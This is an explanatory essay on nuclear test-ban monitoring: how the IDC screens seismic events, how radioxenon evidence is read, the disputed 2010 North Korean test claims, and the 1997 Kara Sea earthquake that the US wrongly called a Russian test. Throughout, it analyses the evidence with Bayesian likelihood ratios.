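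Alvizuri and colleagues compared the waves recorded from the Kiruna event with simulated waves from 40 million possible sources. The best match was a source that collapsed inwards, so the event was not a bomb. The six North Korean tests all best matched sources that pushed outwards. This kind of study can rule out an explosion, but it needs good records from many nearby stations. The Kiruna study included more than 100 stations.

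Deep earthquakes also have weak surface waves, so the mb:Ms test tends to keep them. The depth test is there partly to catch these.

### Why North Korea's tests forced a rethink

The IDC used to apply a different line, Ms = 1.25 mb − 2.2, and removed events that lay above it by more than a margin for error. North Korea's first test, in October 2006, fell close to this line. The second, on 25 May 2009, fell on the earthquake side. The IDC measured it at mb 4.5 and Ms 3.6, which is 0.17 above the line's value at that mb (1.25 × 4.5 − 2.2 = 3.43). The explosion stayed on the list only because this difference was within the margin for error.

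Koch, in *Re-examination of Surface Wave Magnitude Estimates for the North Korean Event*, went back to the records to check the Ms. One station's reading was mostly noise, and seven other stations had usable surface waves that the IDC had not measured. With these changes the average rose to 3.74, and German stations gave a value about 0.1 higher. The better measurements made a known nuclear test look more like an earthquake, and Koch concluded that the old rule might well have screened it out as one.

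Most of the stations with high readings were west and north-west of the test site, so either the explosion sent stronger surface waves that way or the rock along the path carried them unusually well. Averaging over more stations in that direction could not remove the effect.

Anderson and Selby put this problem into a formula. Their test statistic is

Z = [(Ms − mb) − (−1.4)] ÷ √(0.15 + 0.1/n)

The −1.4 is the average of Ms − mb for explosions, and n is the number of stations. The 0.1 represents noise that differs between stations, so its effect shrinks as n grows. The 0.15 represents anything that shifts all the readings of an event together, such as local rock or burial depth, so adding stations doesn't reduce it. For the 2009 test, with Ms 3.687, mb 4.62 and 27 stations, Z is 0.467 ÷ 0.392, or 1.19. An explosion would give a value at least that high about 12% of the time, so the test stays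 on the list. Without the 0.15, Z would be 7.7, and the software would have discarded a nuclear explosion with near certainty.

Outside seismology too, a monitor who treats 27 readings as independent evidence will be far too confident if the readings share a source of error.

The IDC changed the line after Selby, Marshall and Bowers recommended comparing the magnitudes one for one. Leaving out the margin for error, the old rule removed an mb 4.0 event if its Ms was above 2.8, while the new rule removes it only above 3.36. At mb 6.0 the two limits are almost the same, 5.3 and 5.36. The change therefore mainly reduces the risk of removing small explosions, which are the ones a state could hope to hide. The 2009 test has a difference of 0.9, or 0.76 with Koch's higher Ms, and stays on the list under the new rule either way.

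This change corrected the rule but did not explain the test results. *Towards a physical understanding of the mb:Ms Event Screening Criterion* (Selby, 2015) still described the physical basis as not fully understood, since North Korea's first three tests all had higher Ms values than other explosions of similar mb. Bowers and Selby had earlier pointed to India's test of 11 May 1998. Its surface waves were upside down compared with those expected from a simple explosion, probably because the blast released strain already stored in the rock. If surface waves from that release can outweigh the explosion's own, it is not obvious why mb:Ms works at any size. There is also some evidence that earthquakes and explosions become harder to tell apart below about mb 4.5.

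The screening test can also fail simply because an earthquake masks the explosion's surface waves. This happened on 30 May 1998, when Pakistan tested a nuclear device half an hour after an earthquake in Afghanistan.

### Sound in the ocean

An explosion in the sea is very loud, and sound travels very far through deep water. The hydroacoustic test therefore screens out an offshore event if the water was at least a minimum depth, the path to an underwater station was clear, and the station recorded no explosion-like sound. Such an event must have occurred under the seabed, and screening it out relies on the assumption that nobody has drilled a hole there for a bomb.

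Seismologists draw an ellipse around each event's estimated location to show how far off the estimate could be, and the software notes whether the ellipse lies wholly at sea, wholly on land or across the coast. If the ellipse includes land, the event could be an underground test there, and the lack of an explosion's sound in the ocean is no evidence against one.

### The P to S ratio, which the IDC calculates but does not use

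P waves compress rock and S waves shear it sideways. An explosion mainly compresses the rock around it, so its P waves are strong relative to its S waves, while an earthquake produces plenty of both. The difference is clearest at high frequencies, which fade with distance, so seismologists need a station within about 1,900 km. Comparing the two waves can work on events too small for a reliable surface-wave magnitude (Ms).

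Fisk, Bottone and McCartor, in *Regional Seismic Event Characterization Using a Bayesian Kriging Approach*, built a screening test from this ratio at a time when depth and mb:Ms were removing fewer than half of the presumed earthquakes above mb 3.5. They collected recordings of 160 explosions and 4,173 presumed earthquakes. For each station they drew a map of the P/S ratio that an earthquake in any given place would normally show, because some rock absorbs S waves much more than other rock. A new event then receives the value

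λ = (y − μ) ÷ √(σ² + σr²)

where y is the amount by which the event's ratio (as a logarithm) exceeds the map's value, μ is the average of y for known explosions, σ is the uncertainty of the map and σr is the scatter among events. If λ is below −2.576, the ratio is too low for an explosion and the software removes the event. In theory that would wrongly remove one explosion in 200.

None of the available explosions failed the test, because the team had chosen the cut-off to ensure that. Even in a fresh sample of 160, zero failures would be compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 2%. The sample was also lopsided, since 99 of the explosions took place in Nevada. Bowers and Selby make a similar objection to screening in general, that past explosions may be a poor guide to a secret test elsewhere because they come from a few test sites where nobody was trying to hide the seismic signal.

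The measurements are erratic. Bowers and Selby report that the amplitudes of P waves from a single source varied by a factor of up to eight across one group of sensors in Norway, and by a factor of 20 across a network in Kyrgyzstan. For Pakistan's test of 28 May 1998, an automatic system attached the wrong P and S waves to the event, so the P-to-S ratio appeared to fail to identify it as an explosion.

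The CTBTO's technical working group decided against using the score because, according to Villagrán and colleagues, the test "increases the chance of false positives". Here a false positive is an explosion that the software discards, which in monitoring is usually called a miss, the opposite of a false alarm. The IDC still computes and stores the score.

The decision makes sense for a bulletin that serves every government and removes events automatically. But it weakens the screening of small events, where the P/S ratio is most useful and the remaining tests work worst.

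### Twenty-five years of results

The IDC has reviewed about 34,000 to 39,000 events in most years since 2009. The exception was 2011, when the Tōhoku earthquake in Japan and its aftershocks raised the number to 44,761.

The share of events in the "not screened out" category rose from 3.9% in 2009 to 14.0% in 2012 and has stayed between 12% and 15% since then. From 2009 to 2012, the share with insufficient data fell from 29.2% to 18.2%, while the share screened out fell only from 35.9% to 33.9%. Most of the increase therefore seems to come from events that would earlier have received no score. The stricter mb:Ms rule is probably not the main cause, though it may have kept some of these events from being screened out.

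Screening works better for larger events. Between mb 3.5 and 4, the IDC screens out about 45% of events and has too little data on another 38%. Above mb 6, it screens out about 95% and lacks data on only 2%. The share not screened out is highest between mb 4 and 4.5, at roughly a fifth, and falls to about 5% for the largest events. Screening is therefore very effective for large earthquakes, but these would not be mistaken for a secret test anyway. All but the last of North Korea's tests were near or below mb 5, where many more non-nuclear events remain after screening.

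Seismic events in mines are particularly hard to screen. *Regional Signal Characteristics for Use in Screening Seismic Events in Rockburst Areas* (2000) examined more than 1,000 events within 50 km of 35 sites known for rockbursts, in which overstressed rock in a mine suddenly gives way. The screening removed only five events and classed 49 as "not screened out". Most of the rest were too small or had too little data to be screened. Rockbursts are shallow, so the depth test does not help, and most are too weak to produce measurable surface waves at distant stations.

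### The base rate

The IDC categorised 791,820 events between 2001 and 2024. Six of them, or about one in 132,000, were declared nuclear tests. North Korea conducted all six, in 2006, 2009, 2013, 2016 (twice) and 2017.

Screening should improve these odds. Multiplying each year's events by the share "not screened out" that year gives about 92,000 events in that category over the whole period. Koch confirms that the 2009 test was among them. Assuming the other five tests were too, about one in 15,000 of these events was a nuclear test. On that assumption, the category contains 100% of tests and about 11.6% of other events, which gives a likelihood ratio of 8.6, compared with 99 for the imaginary detector at the start.

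The odds look better if one counts only the years in which North Korea tested.

| Year | Events reviewed | Share not screened out | Events not screened out | Declared tests | Tests among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 27,574 | 8.9% | 2,454 | 1 | 1 in 2,454 |
| 2009 | 36,308 | 3.9% | 1,416 | 1 | 1 in 1,416 |
| 2013 | 33,710 | 14.5% | 4,888 | 1 | 1 in 4,888 |
| 2016 | 37,090 | 14.4% | 5,341 | 2 | 1 in 2,671 |
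| 2017 | 34,658 | 13.5% | 4,679 | 1 | 1 in 4,679 |

Even in the best of these years, the category contained more than 1,400 innocent events and one explosion. In the other 19 years, it contained about 73,000 more events and no declared test. At recent rates, about 14 new events are added to the category each day.

The gain is even smaller for the screened bulletin as a whole. The bulletin keeps 68% of all events, so an event's presence there raises the odds of a test by a factor of at most 1.5 (1 ÷ 0.68), which makes it very weak evidence of cheating.

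The base rate also depends on the years chosen. Fisk, Bottone and colleagues (2000), in *Event Characterization Development and Analysis at the Prototype IDC*, counted more than 30,000 events above mb 3.5 in 1996 and 1997, including two Chinese tests at Lop Nor, or about one test in 15,000 events before any screening. Between 2001 and 2024, about one in 91,000 events of that size was a test. The rate fell because fewer governments were testing. Location matters even more, since an event under North Korea's test site starts with a much higher probability of being a test than one under the Pacific.

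All these figures leave out undeclared tests, which nobody can count. Suppose that for every declared test there was a secret one that the IDC detected and did not screen out. The proportion of tests in the "not screened out" category would then double to one in about 7,700. Reaching even 1% would take more than 900 such secret tests in 24 years, or about 38 a year. It is therefore safe to conclude that nearly all the events in the category were not nuclear tests. The figures are much less reassuring about very small tests, because an explosion below mb 3.5 goes into the "not considered" group along with more than 12,000 other events a year.

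Bowers and Selby suggest that national experts could reverse the test and look for events that are unusual for an earthquake in their region. The advantage is that seismologists have recorded many earthquakes but few explosions. The IDC now considers about 23,000 events a year of mb 3.5 or more, so selecting the most unusual 1% would leave about 230 for close study instead of 5,000. This approach would miss an explosion that resembled the local earthquakes, so it suits an analyst setting priorities better than a centre deciding what to delete.

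Seismology alone also cannot distinguish a nuclear explosion from a chemical one of the same size. Telling them apart requires evidence of radioactive debris, but radionuclide detections often match unrelated events by chance. Fernández-Godino, Lucas and Myers (2022), in *Analysis of Data Fusion between Waveform Events and Radionuclide Detections*, found that the IDC's software could link 55% of the 38,037 events of 2021 to at least one radionuclide detection, although there was no known nuclear test that year.

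### Who reads the screened bulletin

Few governments seem to rely on the screening. Villagrán and colleagues count 117 subscriptions to the full reviewed bulletin, 31 to the version that adds the screening categories and 15 to the one that omits screened-out events. They suggest that the figures may reflect less interest in the screened products. They also note that the IDC's training courses for national data centres do not cover the categories.

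Subscriptions are an imperfect measure because they count only automatic email deliveries. The preference still makes sense, since the screened bulletin leaves out only about a third of events, and a government worried about one neighbour can shorten the list much more by ignoring the rest of the world. It may also want to decide for itself which explosions to risk missing.

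## Radioactive xenon and the North Korean claim of 2010

A nuclear explosion, unlike a chemical one, splits uranium or plutonium atoms, so the fragments can show that an explosion was nuclear. After an underground test, most of them stay in the rock, which melts around the bomb and hardens into glass. Xenon is harder to contain because it is a noble gas and hardly reacts with anything. Some of it can escape through cracks or along the tunnel and drift away on the wind.

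A nuclear test does not always leak detectable xenon. The Swedish radionuclide expert De Geer (2012), in *Radionuclide Evidence for Low-Yield Nuclear Testing in North Korea in April/May 2010*, recounts that xenon confirmed that North Korea's first test was nuclear, although its yield was only about 0.9 kilotons of TNT. Nobody detected xenon from the second test, which was about five times as large. Failing to detect xenon is therefore weak evidence that a state has not tested. Civil nuclear plants also release xenon, so detecting it does not prove that a test took place.

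### Four isotopes and a civil background

The IMS measures four forms of radioactive xenon. An "m" marks a nucleus that carries extra energy.

| Isotope | Half-life | Share left after three days |
|---|---|---|
| Xenon-135 | 9.1 hours | 0.4% |
| Xenon-133m | 2.2 days | 39% |
| Xenon-133 | 5.2 days | 67% |
| Xenon-131m | 11.8 days | 84% |

One common instrument, SAUNA, draws about a cubic metre of air an hour through charcoal for 12 hours. It then purifies the xenon for about 7 hours and counts radioactive decays for another 11. It can detect xenon-133 at about 0.2 millibecquerels per cubic metre, which is one decay every 83 minutes in each cubic metre of air.

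An instrument that sensitive also picks up xenon from reactors and medical isotope plants. The isotope plants irradiate uranium for a few days and then dissolve it to extract molybdenum-99, whose decay product hospitals use in scans. Dissolving the uranium releases xenon. Because the irradiation was short, the mixture of xenon isotopes looks more like a bomb's than the mixture from a power reactor does.

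In *Statistical Hypotheses and Associated Thresholds for CTBT-Relevant Nuclear Event Screening* (2024), Liu, Kunkle and colleagues at the CTBTO attribute most of the network's detections to civil plants. The IDC grades a sample A if it contains no detectable xenon, B if the level is normal for that station and C if it is anomalous. It sets the boundary between B and C from the station's earlier samples, for example those of the past 365 days. A grade of C therefore means only that the reading was unusual for that station.

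Even a modest error rate produces many anomalies. Liu and colleagues discuss setting the limit for abnormal isotope ratios at a level that 5% of ordinary readings would exceed. If each of the 40 planned xenon stations took one sample a day and every sample contained measurable xenon, the network would examine 14,600 samples a year. Of these, 730 would exceed the limit even without a nuclear test. The real number depends on how often each station detects xenon, which varies greatly with its distance from the nearest plant.

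### Isotope ratios and the wind

The four isotopes decay at different speeds, so the ratios between them help identify the source and its age. The IDC flags a sample as possibly coming from an explosion if a ratio is above a set value. Liu and colleagues calculated how the ratios would change after an explosion if the xenon stayed mixed with the elements that decay into it.

| Ratio | Current flag | Proposed flag | After 1 day | After 2 days | After 5 days | After 10 days |
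|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xenon-135 to xenon-133 | 5 | 1 | 7.9 | 1.3 | 0.009 | Almost 0 |
| Xenon-133m to xenon-133 | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.065 | 0.053 | 0.030 | 0.011 |
| Xenon-133m to xenon-131m | 2 | 10 | 155 | 118 | 56 | 13 |
| Xenon-133 to xenon-131m | 1,000 | 500 | 2,410 | 2,250 | 1,840 | 1,240 |

Air usually takes one to a few days to reach a station. By then the first two ratios from a real explosion would normally have fallen below the current flags, so the paper concludes that these flags "do not work". Xenon from civil sources can also exceed them. At a station in Charlottesville, Virginia, more than 5% of the xenon-135 to xenon-133 ratios measured over about ten years were above the flag, whether the current or the proposed value was used. When two ratios were plotted against each other, all of these samples fell in the civil range.

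Isotope ratios fail to flag a nuclear test when the xenon leaks out late. Three samples at Takasaki in Japan contained xenon that had escaped weeks after North Korea's 2013 test. Their ratios of xenon-133 to xenon-131m were between 0.1 and 1, which is normal for Takasaki and at least a thousand times below the level that triggers the current flag. The samples stood out only when analysts also looked at the xenon concentrations.

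The other way to find a source is to run the weather backwards. A computer model follows the sampled air back in time and calculates how much a release at each point on the map would have been diluted on its way to the station. Dividing the measured concentration by the dilution gives the size of the release:

release = concentration at the station ÷ dilution factor

A weak source nearby and a strong one far away can produce the same reading, so the map shows where the source probably was only if something else limits its strength. The size of the release is also uncertain. For one sample from Okinawa, De Geer's estimate ranged from the equivalent of 0.04 to 12 tons of TNT, depending mainly on which of three plausible dilution factors he used.

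### De Geer's case for two secret tests

In May 2010, four stations around North Korea recorded unusual radioactivity within ten days. The station at Geojin belongs to South Korea, and the other three belong to the IMS.

| Station | What it detected | Sampling dates | Highest level (millibecquerels per cubic metre) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geojin, South Korea | Xenon-133 and xenon-135 | 13 May | 2.45 and 10.0 |
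| Takasaki, Japan | Xenon-133 | 15–19 May | 1.49 |
| Okinawa, Japan | Barium-140 and lanthanum-140 | 15–23 May | 0.082 |
| Ussuriysk, Russia | Lanthanum-140 | 15–19 May | 0.012 |

De Geer's argument rests mainly on the barium. Barium-140 is a solid, and a release of solid fission products normally includes iodine and tellurium, which none of the stations found. De Geer inferred that the barium had left the ground as xenon-140, a gas that decays into barium-140 by way of caesium. Xenon-140 has a half-life of 13.6 seconds, so it must have escaped almost at once, through something that held back everything except noble gases. An explosion under rock could release xenon in this way, but a reactor accident could hardly release so much short-lived gas without also releasing iodine.

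Barium-140 decays into lanthanum-140 at a known rate, and the ratio of the two at Okinawa dated the release to about 06:00 UTC on 11 May, with a margin of error of 18 hours after and 30 hours before. The wind calculations were consistent with a source in North Korea. No seismic network had reported an explosion, so De Geer inferred that the yield was below 50 tons, or up to about 200 tons if a cavity had muffled the explosion.

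The xenon at Geojin fit less well. A fresh explosion should have produced detectable xenon-133m, and the station reported none. De Geer explained this by supposing that the cavity already contained xenon-133 from an earlier test. On 12 May a North Korean newspaper had announced a success in nuclear fusion on 15 April, so he looked for traces from around that date and found two weak ones, xenon at Takasaki from 20 April and caesium-137 at Okinawa a week later. Because he searched with a date already in mind, these traces add little to the case.

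De Geer later withdrew his claim that an April test was needed to explain the data. In *Reinforced evidence of a low-yield nuclear test in North Korea* (2013), he attributed the odd xenon ratios to cooling lava, which would trap tellurium before it could decay into xenon. The paper also reported cerium-141 in two of the eight Okinawa samples, after a second look at spectra in which the laboratories had reported none. Cerium-141 comes from a xenon isotope with a half-life of 1.7 seconds, so it would point even more strongly to an explosion. The better of the two measurements was about three times its uncertainty. Noise would produce a peak that large in at least one of eight samples less than 1% of the time, so the second look does not undermine this evidence as it does the April traces.

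De Geer also stressed that Geojin had never recorded such a signal before, but the station had opened only in September 2007. If each of 40 stations produced one unprecedented reading every three years, the network would produce about 13 a year. The Geojin numbers had reached the public through a South Korean politician, and De Geer had to estimate their uncertainties himself.

The barium is much harder to dismiss. In Scientific American's *Isotopes Hint at North Korean Nuclear Weapons Tests in 2010*, De Geer describes specialists' reaction to the IMS data as "Hell, we cannot explain them". According to his second paper, checks of nuclear installations in the region found no other source. He did not rule out a test just across the Chinese or Russian border or a deliberate release meant to fool the network, but he thought both very unlikely.

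### The seismic searches

The 50-ton limit came from a telephone call to the Norwegian seismic centre NORSAR, according to the seismologist Paul Richards's slides, *Evaluation of a Seismic Event, 12 May 2010, in North Korea* (2015). It described what a network would normally detect, and a deliberate search can find much smaller explosions.

Schaff, Kim and Richards made such a search with waveform cross-correlation in *Seismological Constraints on Proposed Low-Yield Nuclear Testing in Particular Regions* (2012). Their templates were records of the 2006 and 2009 tests from Mudanjiang, a Chinese station about 370 km from the test site. They searched the five days that De Geer had proposed, 14–16 April and 10–11 May. As a check, they ran the 2006 template over the record of the 2009 explosion, which gave a clear spike with a correlation coefficient of 0.20. No coefficient in the five days exceeded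 0.07.

From this they calculated that any explosion near the test site was below magnitude 1.15 on the April days and 1.39 on the May days. A standard formula for explosions in hard rock turns magnitude into yield:

magnitude = 4.25 + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield in kilotons)

A magnitude of 1.39 corresponds to a yield of about 0.15 tons. The team claimed only that no well-coupled explosion above about a ton had occurred there. That caution seems wise, because ordinary detection at Mudanjiang had missed five of ten chemical blasts of one to two tons in 1998. Elsewhere in North Korea, where the team had no templates, the limit was about magnitude 2.

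Richards told State of the Planet (2012) that with a false alarm "you could start a war". De Geer replied that the search did not contradict him, because a muffled explosion of tens of tons could look like one of less than a ton. He was right about that, but his hypothesis had become harder to test, because seismologists cannot confirm an explosion whose signal is too weak to detect.

Miao Zhang and Lianxing Wen then reported an event that the first search had missed by about nine minutes. Their 2015 paper, several pages of which Richards reproduces, covered all of April and May 2010 with seven Chinese stations within 200 km of the test site. They used the 2009 and 2013 tests as templates, moved the assumed source around a grid, and averaged the match over all the stations. Only one event passed their threshold of 0.25, at 00:08:45 UTC on 12 May, and they found nothing in mid-April. They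 put the May event less than a kilometre from the 2009 test, judged from its P/S ratios that it was an explosion, and estimated the yield at 2.9 tons, give or take 0.8.

The date of the seismic event agreed with the radionuclide evidence, but its yield was far below the 50 to 200 tons first proposed. Zhang and Wen suggested that a cavity might have muffled the explosion. 38 North's *The Great 2010 DPRK Nuclear Test Debate Continues* (2015) pointed out that the first media report of the newspaper announcement came more than seven hours before the seismic event. An analyst can therefore treat either the announcement or the seismic event as support for a test in May, but hardly both. The article also found the satellite images inconclusive.

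### An earthquake after all?

For *Evaluation of a Seismic Event, 12 May 2010, in North Korea*, Kim, Richards and colleagues obtained records from other stations in north-east China. They agreed that a seismic event had occurred, with a magnitude of about 1.5, but located it between 4 and 10 km south-west of the 2009 test and classified it as an earthquake.

Their method used the ratio between P and S waves at four frequencies, from 6 to 9 Hz. They measured these ratios for 12 known earthquakes and 12 known explosions at Mudanjiang, then found the weighted sum that best separated the two groups. A score above zero indicates an explosion. The method classified all 24 events correctly, with a theoretical error rate of 1.15%, or 0.57% when the team used ground motion in all three directions. The 2006 and 2009 tests, recorded at the new stations, scored as explosions. The event of 12 May scored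 as an earthquake, and did so again when the team read the ratios off Zhang and Wen's own graph.

Drawing the line at zero treats an earthquake and an explosion as equally likely beforehand. Under the method's assumptions, the score is the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio, so the line can be moved for other prior odds. If earthquakes were 100 times as likely as explosions, an event would have to score above 4.6 (ln 100) for an explosion to be the more probable explanation. An analyst who thought the barium made an explosion 100 times as likely as an earthquake would classify any event scoring above −4.6 as an explosion.

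The sign of the scores is more reliable than their size. An average explosion in the training set has a score of about 10, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 31,000. Twenty-four events are too few to support a ratio that large. Mudanjiang also had no usable record of the disputed event, so the team had to apply a rule learned there to other stations. Zhang and Wen, however, had compared their event with only two tests and three earthquakes, and had set no numerical criterion.

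Seismologists still disagree about whether the event was an explosion. *Reexamination confirming additional seismic evidence* (2025) used the same Chinese network as Kim and colleagues, put the event within 2 km of the 2009 test and classified it as a small explosion. It argued that the P/S ratio varies so much between stations that each needs its own criterion. In September 2025, Kim's *Identification of Small Seismic Events Around Underground Nuclear Test Site* still described the event as a small earthquake. Even if it was an explosion, it may not have been nuclear. It happened at 9:08 a.m. Korean time on a Wednesday, during normal working hours, and could have been blasting for a tunnel.

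### When two weak signals multiply

Zhang and Wen presented the tremor and the radionuclides as supporting each other. In the odds form of Bayes' rule, two pieces of evidence that each have a likelihood ratio of 10 combine into a ratio of 100, but only if they are conditionally independent. This means that the first piece must not make the second more likely, whether one assumes that there was a test or that there was none.

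The four radionuclide stations do not pass this test very well. If each detection alone were five times as likely after a nuclear test as without one, four independent detections would give a combined ratio of 5⁴, or 625. But if one cloud from an unknown civil release had crossed the region, several stations would have recorded it, and the combined ratio could be little more than 5. The actual ratio is somewhere in between, because the stations found different isotopes and De Geer needed separate releases to explain them.

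The same problem affects seismic stations. Kim and colleagues calculated the chance that random noise would produce a match at each of five stations, multiplied the five chances and got about one in 77 billion. Multiplying is valid for noise that differs from station to station, but a wave from elsewhere crosses them all. *Effects of stochastic and natural seismic noise* (Kitov, 2026) reports that computer-generated noise produced almost no false events off Kamchatka, while waves from the great Japanese earthquake of 2011 produced many. This objection does not apply to the event of 12 May, because several stations recorded its P and S waves at the right times. The tiny probability still bears only on whether something happened, not on whether it was a bomb.

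A tremor and a radioactive cloud with different causes are independent in the required sense, but the search can still introduce error. Zhang and Wen looked for a tremor because De Geer had reported a cloud, and small tremors are so common that a wide enough search will always find one.

Published rates make it possible to estimate how wide is too wide. Schaff, Kim and Richards, in *Background Seismicity for parts of the northern Korean peninsula*, found a background of about 200 seismic events a year, including mine blasts, within about 500 km of the test site. A circle of 10 km radius has 1/2,500 of that area, so if the events were spread evenly, the expected number in it would be 0.08 a year, or about 0.0004 in two days (0.08 × 2 ÷ 365). The chance of at least one event is 1 − e⁻ⁿ, where n is the expected number.

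The last column of the table adjusts for the event's small size. If the catalogue is complete only down to magnitude 2, there should be about four times as many events down to magnitude 1.4, under the rule that earthquakes become ten times as common with each unit decrease in magnitude. Hagap is a tunnel complex that De Geer considered as another possible test site.

| What would count as a match | Expected by chance | Chance of at least one | Chance with four times as many events |
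|---|---|---|---|
| Within 10 km of the test site, in two given days | 0.0004 | 0.04% | 0.2% |
| Within 10 km of the test site or Hagap, at any time in April or May | 0.027 | 2.6% | 10% |
| Within 100 km of the test site, in two given days | 0.044 | 4.3% | 16% |
| Within 500 km of the test site, in two given days | 1.1 | 67% | 99% |

The event meets the strictest definition in the table, but that definition may not be the fair one. De Geer had proposed tests in both April and May, and his second paper suggested that the site lay further south than the known one, so a tremor in mid-April or near Hagap would probably have counted as confirmation too. The chance of a coincidence has to include every event that people would have accepted as confirmation.

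If a real test were certain to produce a match, the likelihood ratio would be about 2,300 using the first row, about 38 using the second, and about 10 using the second with four times as many events. An analyst who put the probability of a test at 50% based on the radionuclides would raise it to 99.96%, 97% or 91%, respectively. A muffled test might well produce no detectable tremor, which would lower all three probabilities.

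A cruder calculation doesn't require an earthquake rate. Zhang and Wen found one event in 61 days. If it had occurred at a random time, the chance of it falling in a given two-day window would have been 2 in 61, or about 3%, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 30.

The test site seems to have had fewer earthquakes than its surroundings. Kitov and colleagues found no events there between January 2009 and May 2014 apart from the tests, although their method would probably have missed anything as small as magnitude 1.5. Kim and colleagues searched two years of records for similar events nearby, using the disputed event as a template, and found none. That result is compatible with a true rate of up to 1.5 events a year, which would leave a 5% chance of finding none in two years. At that rate, the chance of a coincidental event in two given days would be about 0.8%.

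So the timing is evidence for a test, though far weaker than it first appears, and the P/S ratios are evidence against one. If the ratios favour an earthquake by about 40 to 1, they cancel the match in the second row and return the analyst to even odds. Stronger evidence for an earthquake would not lower the odds much further, because a muffled test could have left no seismic trace. The barium at Okinawa would still need an explanation, which an on-site inspection might have provided if the treaty had been in force.

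## The Kara Sea earthquake of 1997, mistaken for a Russian test

The argument over North Korea has mostly stayed among scientists, but in August 1997 the United States government formally complained to Russia about a nuclear test that had not happened. It was reacting to a tremor, almost certainly an earthquake, under the Kara Sea, more than 100 km from the Russian test site on the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya.

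### An accusation within four days

The tremor, of about magnitude 3.5, occurred at 02:11 GMT on Saturday 16 August. Computers at the prototype of the IDC, then in Arlington, Virginia, located it at sea within about an hour. Analysts there confirmed the location two days later.

*U.S. Officials Acted Hastily In Nuclear Test Accusation* (Smith, 1997), published in the Washington Post, reconstructs how the intelligence agencies handled the data. On 18 August the CIA called together about ten specialists from several agencies. They discarded the readings from Russia and Sweden because they thought those sensors were poorly calibrated, and concluded that the event had probably happened at sea but could have happened at the test site. The alert to senior officials nevertheless placed the event definitely at the test site, and by mistake listed the coordinates of an earlier Russian nuclear test.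 One recipient remembered the alert as expressing "very high confidence" that there had been an explosion at Novaya Zemlya.

On 20 August American diplomats complained to the Russian ambassador in Washington and to the Foreign Ministry in Moscow. The next day Frode Ringdal, the director of NORSAR, faxed the Pentagon that the event was "quite confidently located offshore", at least 100 km from the test site. A week later the Washington Times quoted Pentagon officials who had "high confidence" that the event was a nuclear test of between 100 and 1,000 tons.

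The yield estimate was also too high. Sykes (1997) explained in *Small Earthquake Near Russian Test Site Leads to U.S. Charges of Cheating* that Scandinavian stations record unusually strong waves from Novaya Zemlya, which inflates the magnitude of small events that few other stations detect. Sykes, a seismologist at Columbia University, corrected for this and got a magnitude of 3.25. An explosion of that magnitude would have had a yield of about 50 tons.

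A spokesman for Russia's atomic energy ministry told Bellona (1997) that the tremor was natural activity on the sea floor, though he gave it a magnitude of only 1 to 2. Russia also demanded an apology, according to RFE/RL.

The CIA's director, George Tenet, eventually asked four outside experts to review the case. On 4 November, 80 days after the tremor, the CIA announced their conclusion that it was "almost certainly" unconnected with the test site and was not nuclear. The experts would not say whether it was an earthquake or a non-nuclear explosion.

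### Arrival times, an aftershock and a disputed ratio

P waves travel nearly twice as fast as S waves, so the delay between them shows how far away the source is. At Lahti in Finland, a station the United States used to monitor the test site, the delay was almost the same as for the last Soviet test, in October 1990. Analysts seem to have inferred from this that the 1997 event came from the same place. But the delay at a single station gives only a distance, and van der Vink, Park and colleagues (1998), in *False Accusations, Undetected Tests and Implications for the CTB Treaty*, pointed out that the test site and the earthquake were almost equally far from Lahti.

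At Kevo, a station in northern Finland, the delay was about eight seconds longer than for the 1990 test. Richards and Kim (1997), in *Testing the nuclear test-ban treaty*, put the new event 1,127 km from Kevo and the 1990 test 1,048 km away. The new event was therefore 79 km further away and could not have happened at the test site. *The 16 August 1997 Novaya Zemlya seismic event* (1997), a study from Los Alamos National Laboratory, also used the delay at a station on Spitsbergen and placed the source under the Kara Sea.

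Kevo did not belong to the IMS. The nearest IMS station, in northern Norway, was under repair after a power surge.

The sea is about 400 metres deep at that point. A test there would have needed a large drilling operation or left traces in the water or the air, and the CIA found no sign of either. NORSAR also found an aftershock of magnitude 2.6 from the same place about four hours later. Earthquakes often have aftershocks, but Richards and Kim argued that a small nuclear explosion at Novaya Zemlya would not produce a detectable one.

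The P/S ratio was more controversial. At Kevo the high-frequency P waves were weak relative to the S waves, as they are for earthquakes, and the Los Alamos study found the same. Sykes cited Ringdal's fax as further support. Yet Ringdal called the ratio inconclusive in *The seismic event near Novaya Zemlya on 16 August 1997* (1997) and explained why in *Seismic monitoring of the Barents/Kara sea region* (1998). In NORSAR's records of Soviet tests, the ratio rose with the size of the explosion. The 1990 test was about a hundred times larger than the 1997 event, so the 1997 event might have looked like an earthquake partly because it was small. This trend is a reason for caution but doesn't refute the P/S evidence, because NORSAR had measured it only at lower frequencies than Richards and Kim used.

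In their 1998 paper, the Norwegian and Russian scientists still considered the type of source unresolved, although they had no doubt about the location. The CIA panel's refusal to call the event an earthquake therefore had more scientific support than its critics acknowledged. *Testing the CTB Regime*, an Arms Control Association editorial on the panel's findings, called the refusal an "evasion".

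Later work strengthened the case for an earthquake. Schweitzer and Kennett (2002), in *Comparison of location procedures*, reread the records of 23 stations and put the source at least 10 km down, probably at about 20 km. They also found none of the reverberation that the gas bubble from an underwater explosion produces. The depth is less certain than it looks, because it depends on one station, at Amderma on the Russian coast. Another NORSAR paper, *Research in regional seismic monitoring* (Ringdal 2002), could not rule out a depth of zero for any of the events it analysed in that area.

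### What the activity at the test site was worth

American satellites had photographed equipment going down holes at the test site and cables running to nearby buildings. Russia's atomic energy minister had recently visited. One analyst told Smith that the activity on 14 and 16 August was "a dead ringer" for earlier tests.

Russia said it was conducting experiments without nuclear fission. In such subcritical experiments, chemical explosives compress plutonium or a similar material without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. The CTBT allows them, and the United States was conducting its own in Nevada. Van der Vink and colleagues note that the preparations are nearly identical to those for a nuclear test, so the two are hard to tell apart in satellite images.

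It was still reasonable to let the activity raise the odds. A nuclear test needs preparations, whereas an earthquake happens regardless of what anyone is doing at the site. The chance that an earthquake coincides with such activity is simply the share of days on which the activity is visible. The likelihood ratio is therefore

likelihood ratio = 1 ÷ share of days with test-like activity

An analyst can estimate the prior odds from NORSAR's list of tremors near Novaya Zemlya. Excluding the 1997 aftershock, the list has five of magnitude 2.5 or more between 1992 and mid-2002, or about one every two years. If the analyst also expected Russia to carry out one secret test every 20 years, the prior odds that a tremor in the area was a test would be 1 to 10, a probability of about 9%. That is far higher than for a tremor elsewhere, because the area has so few earthquakes.

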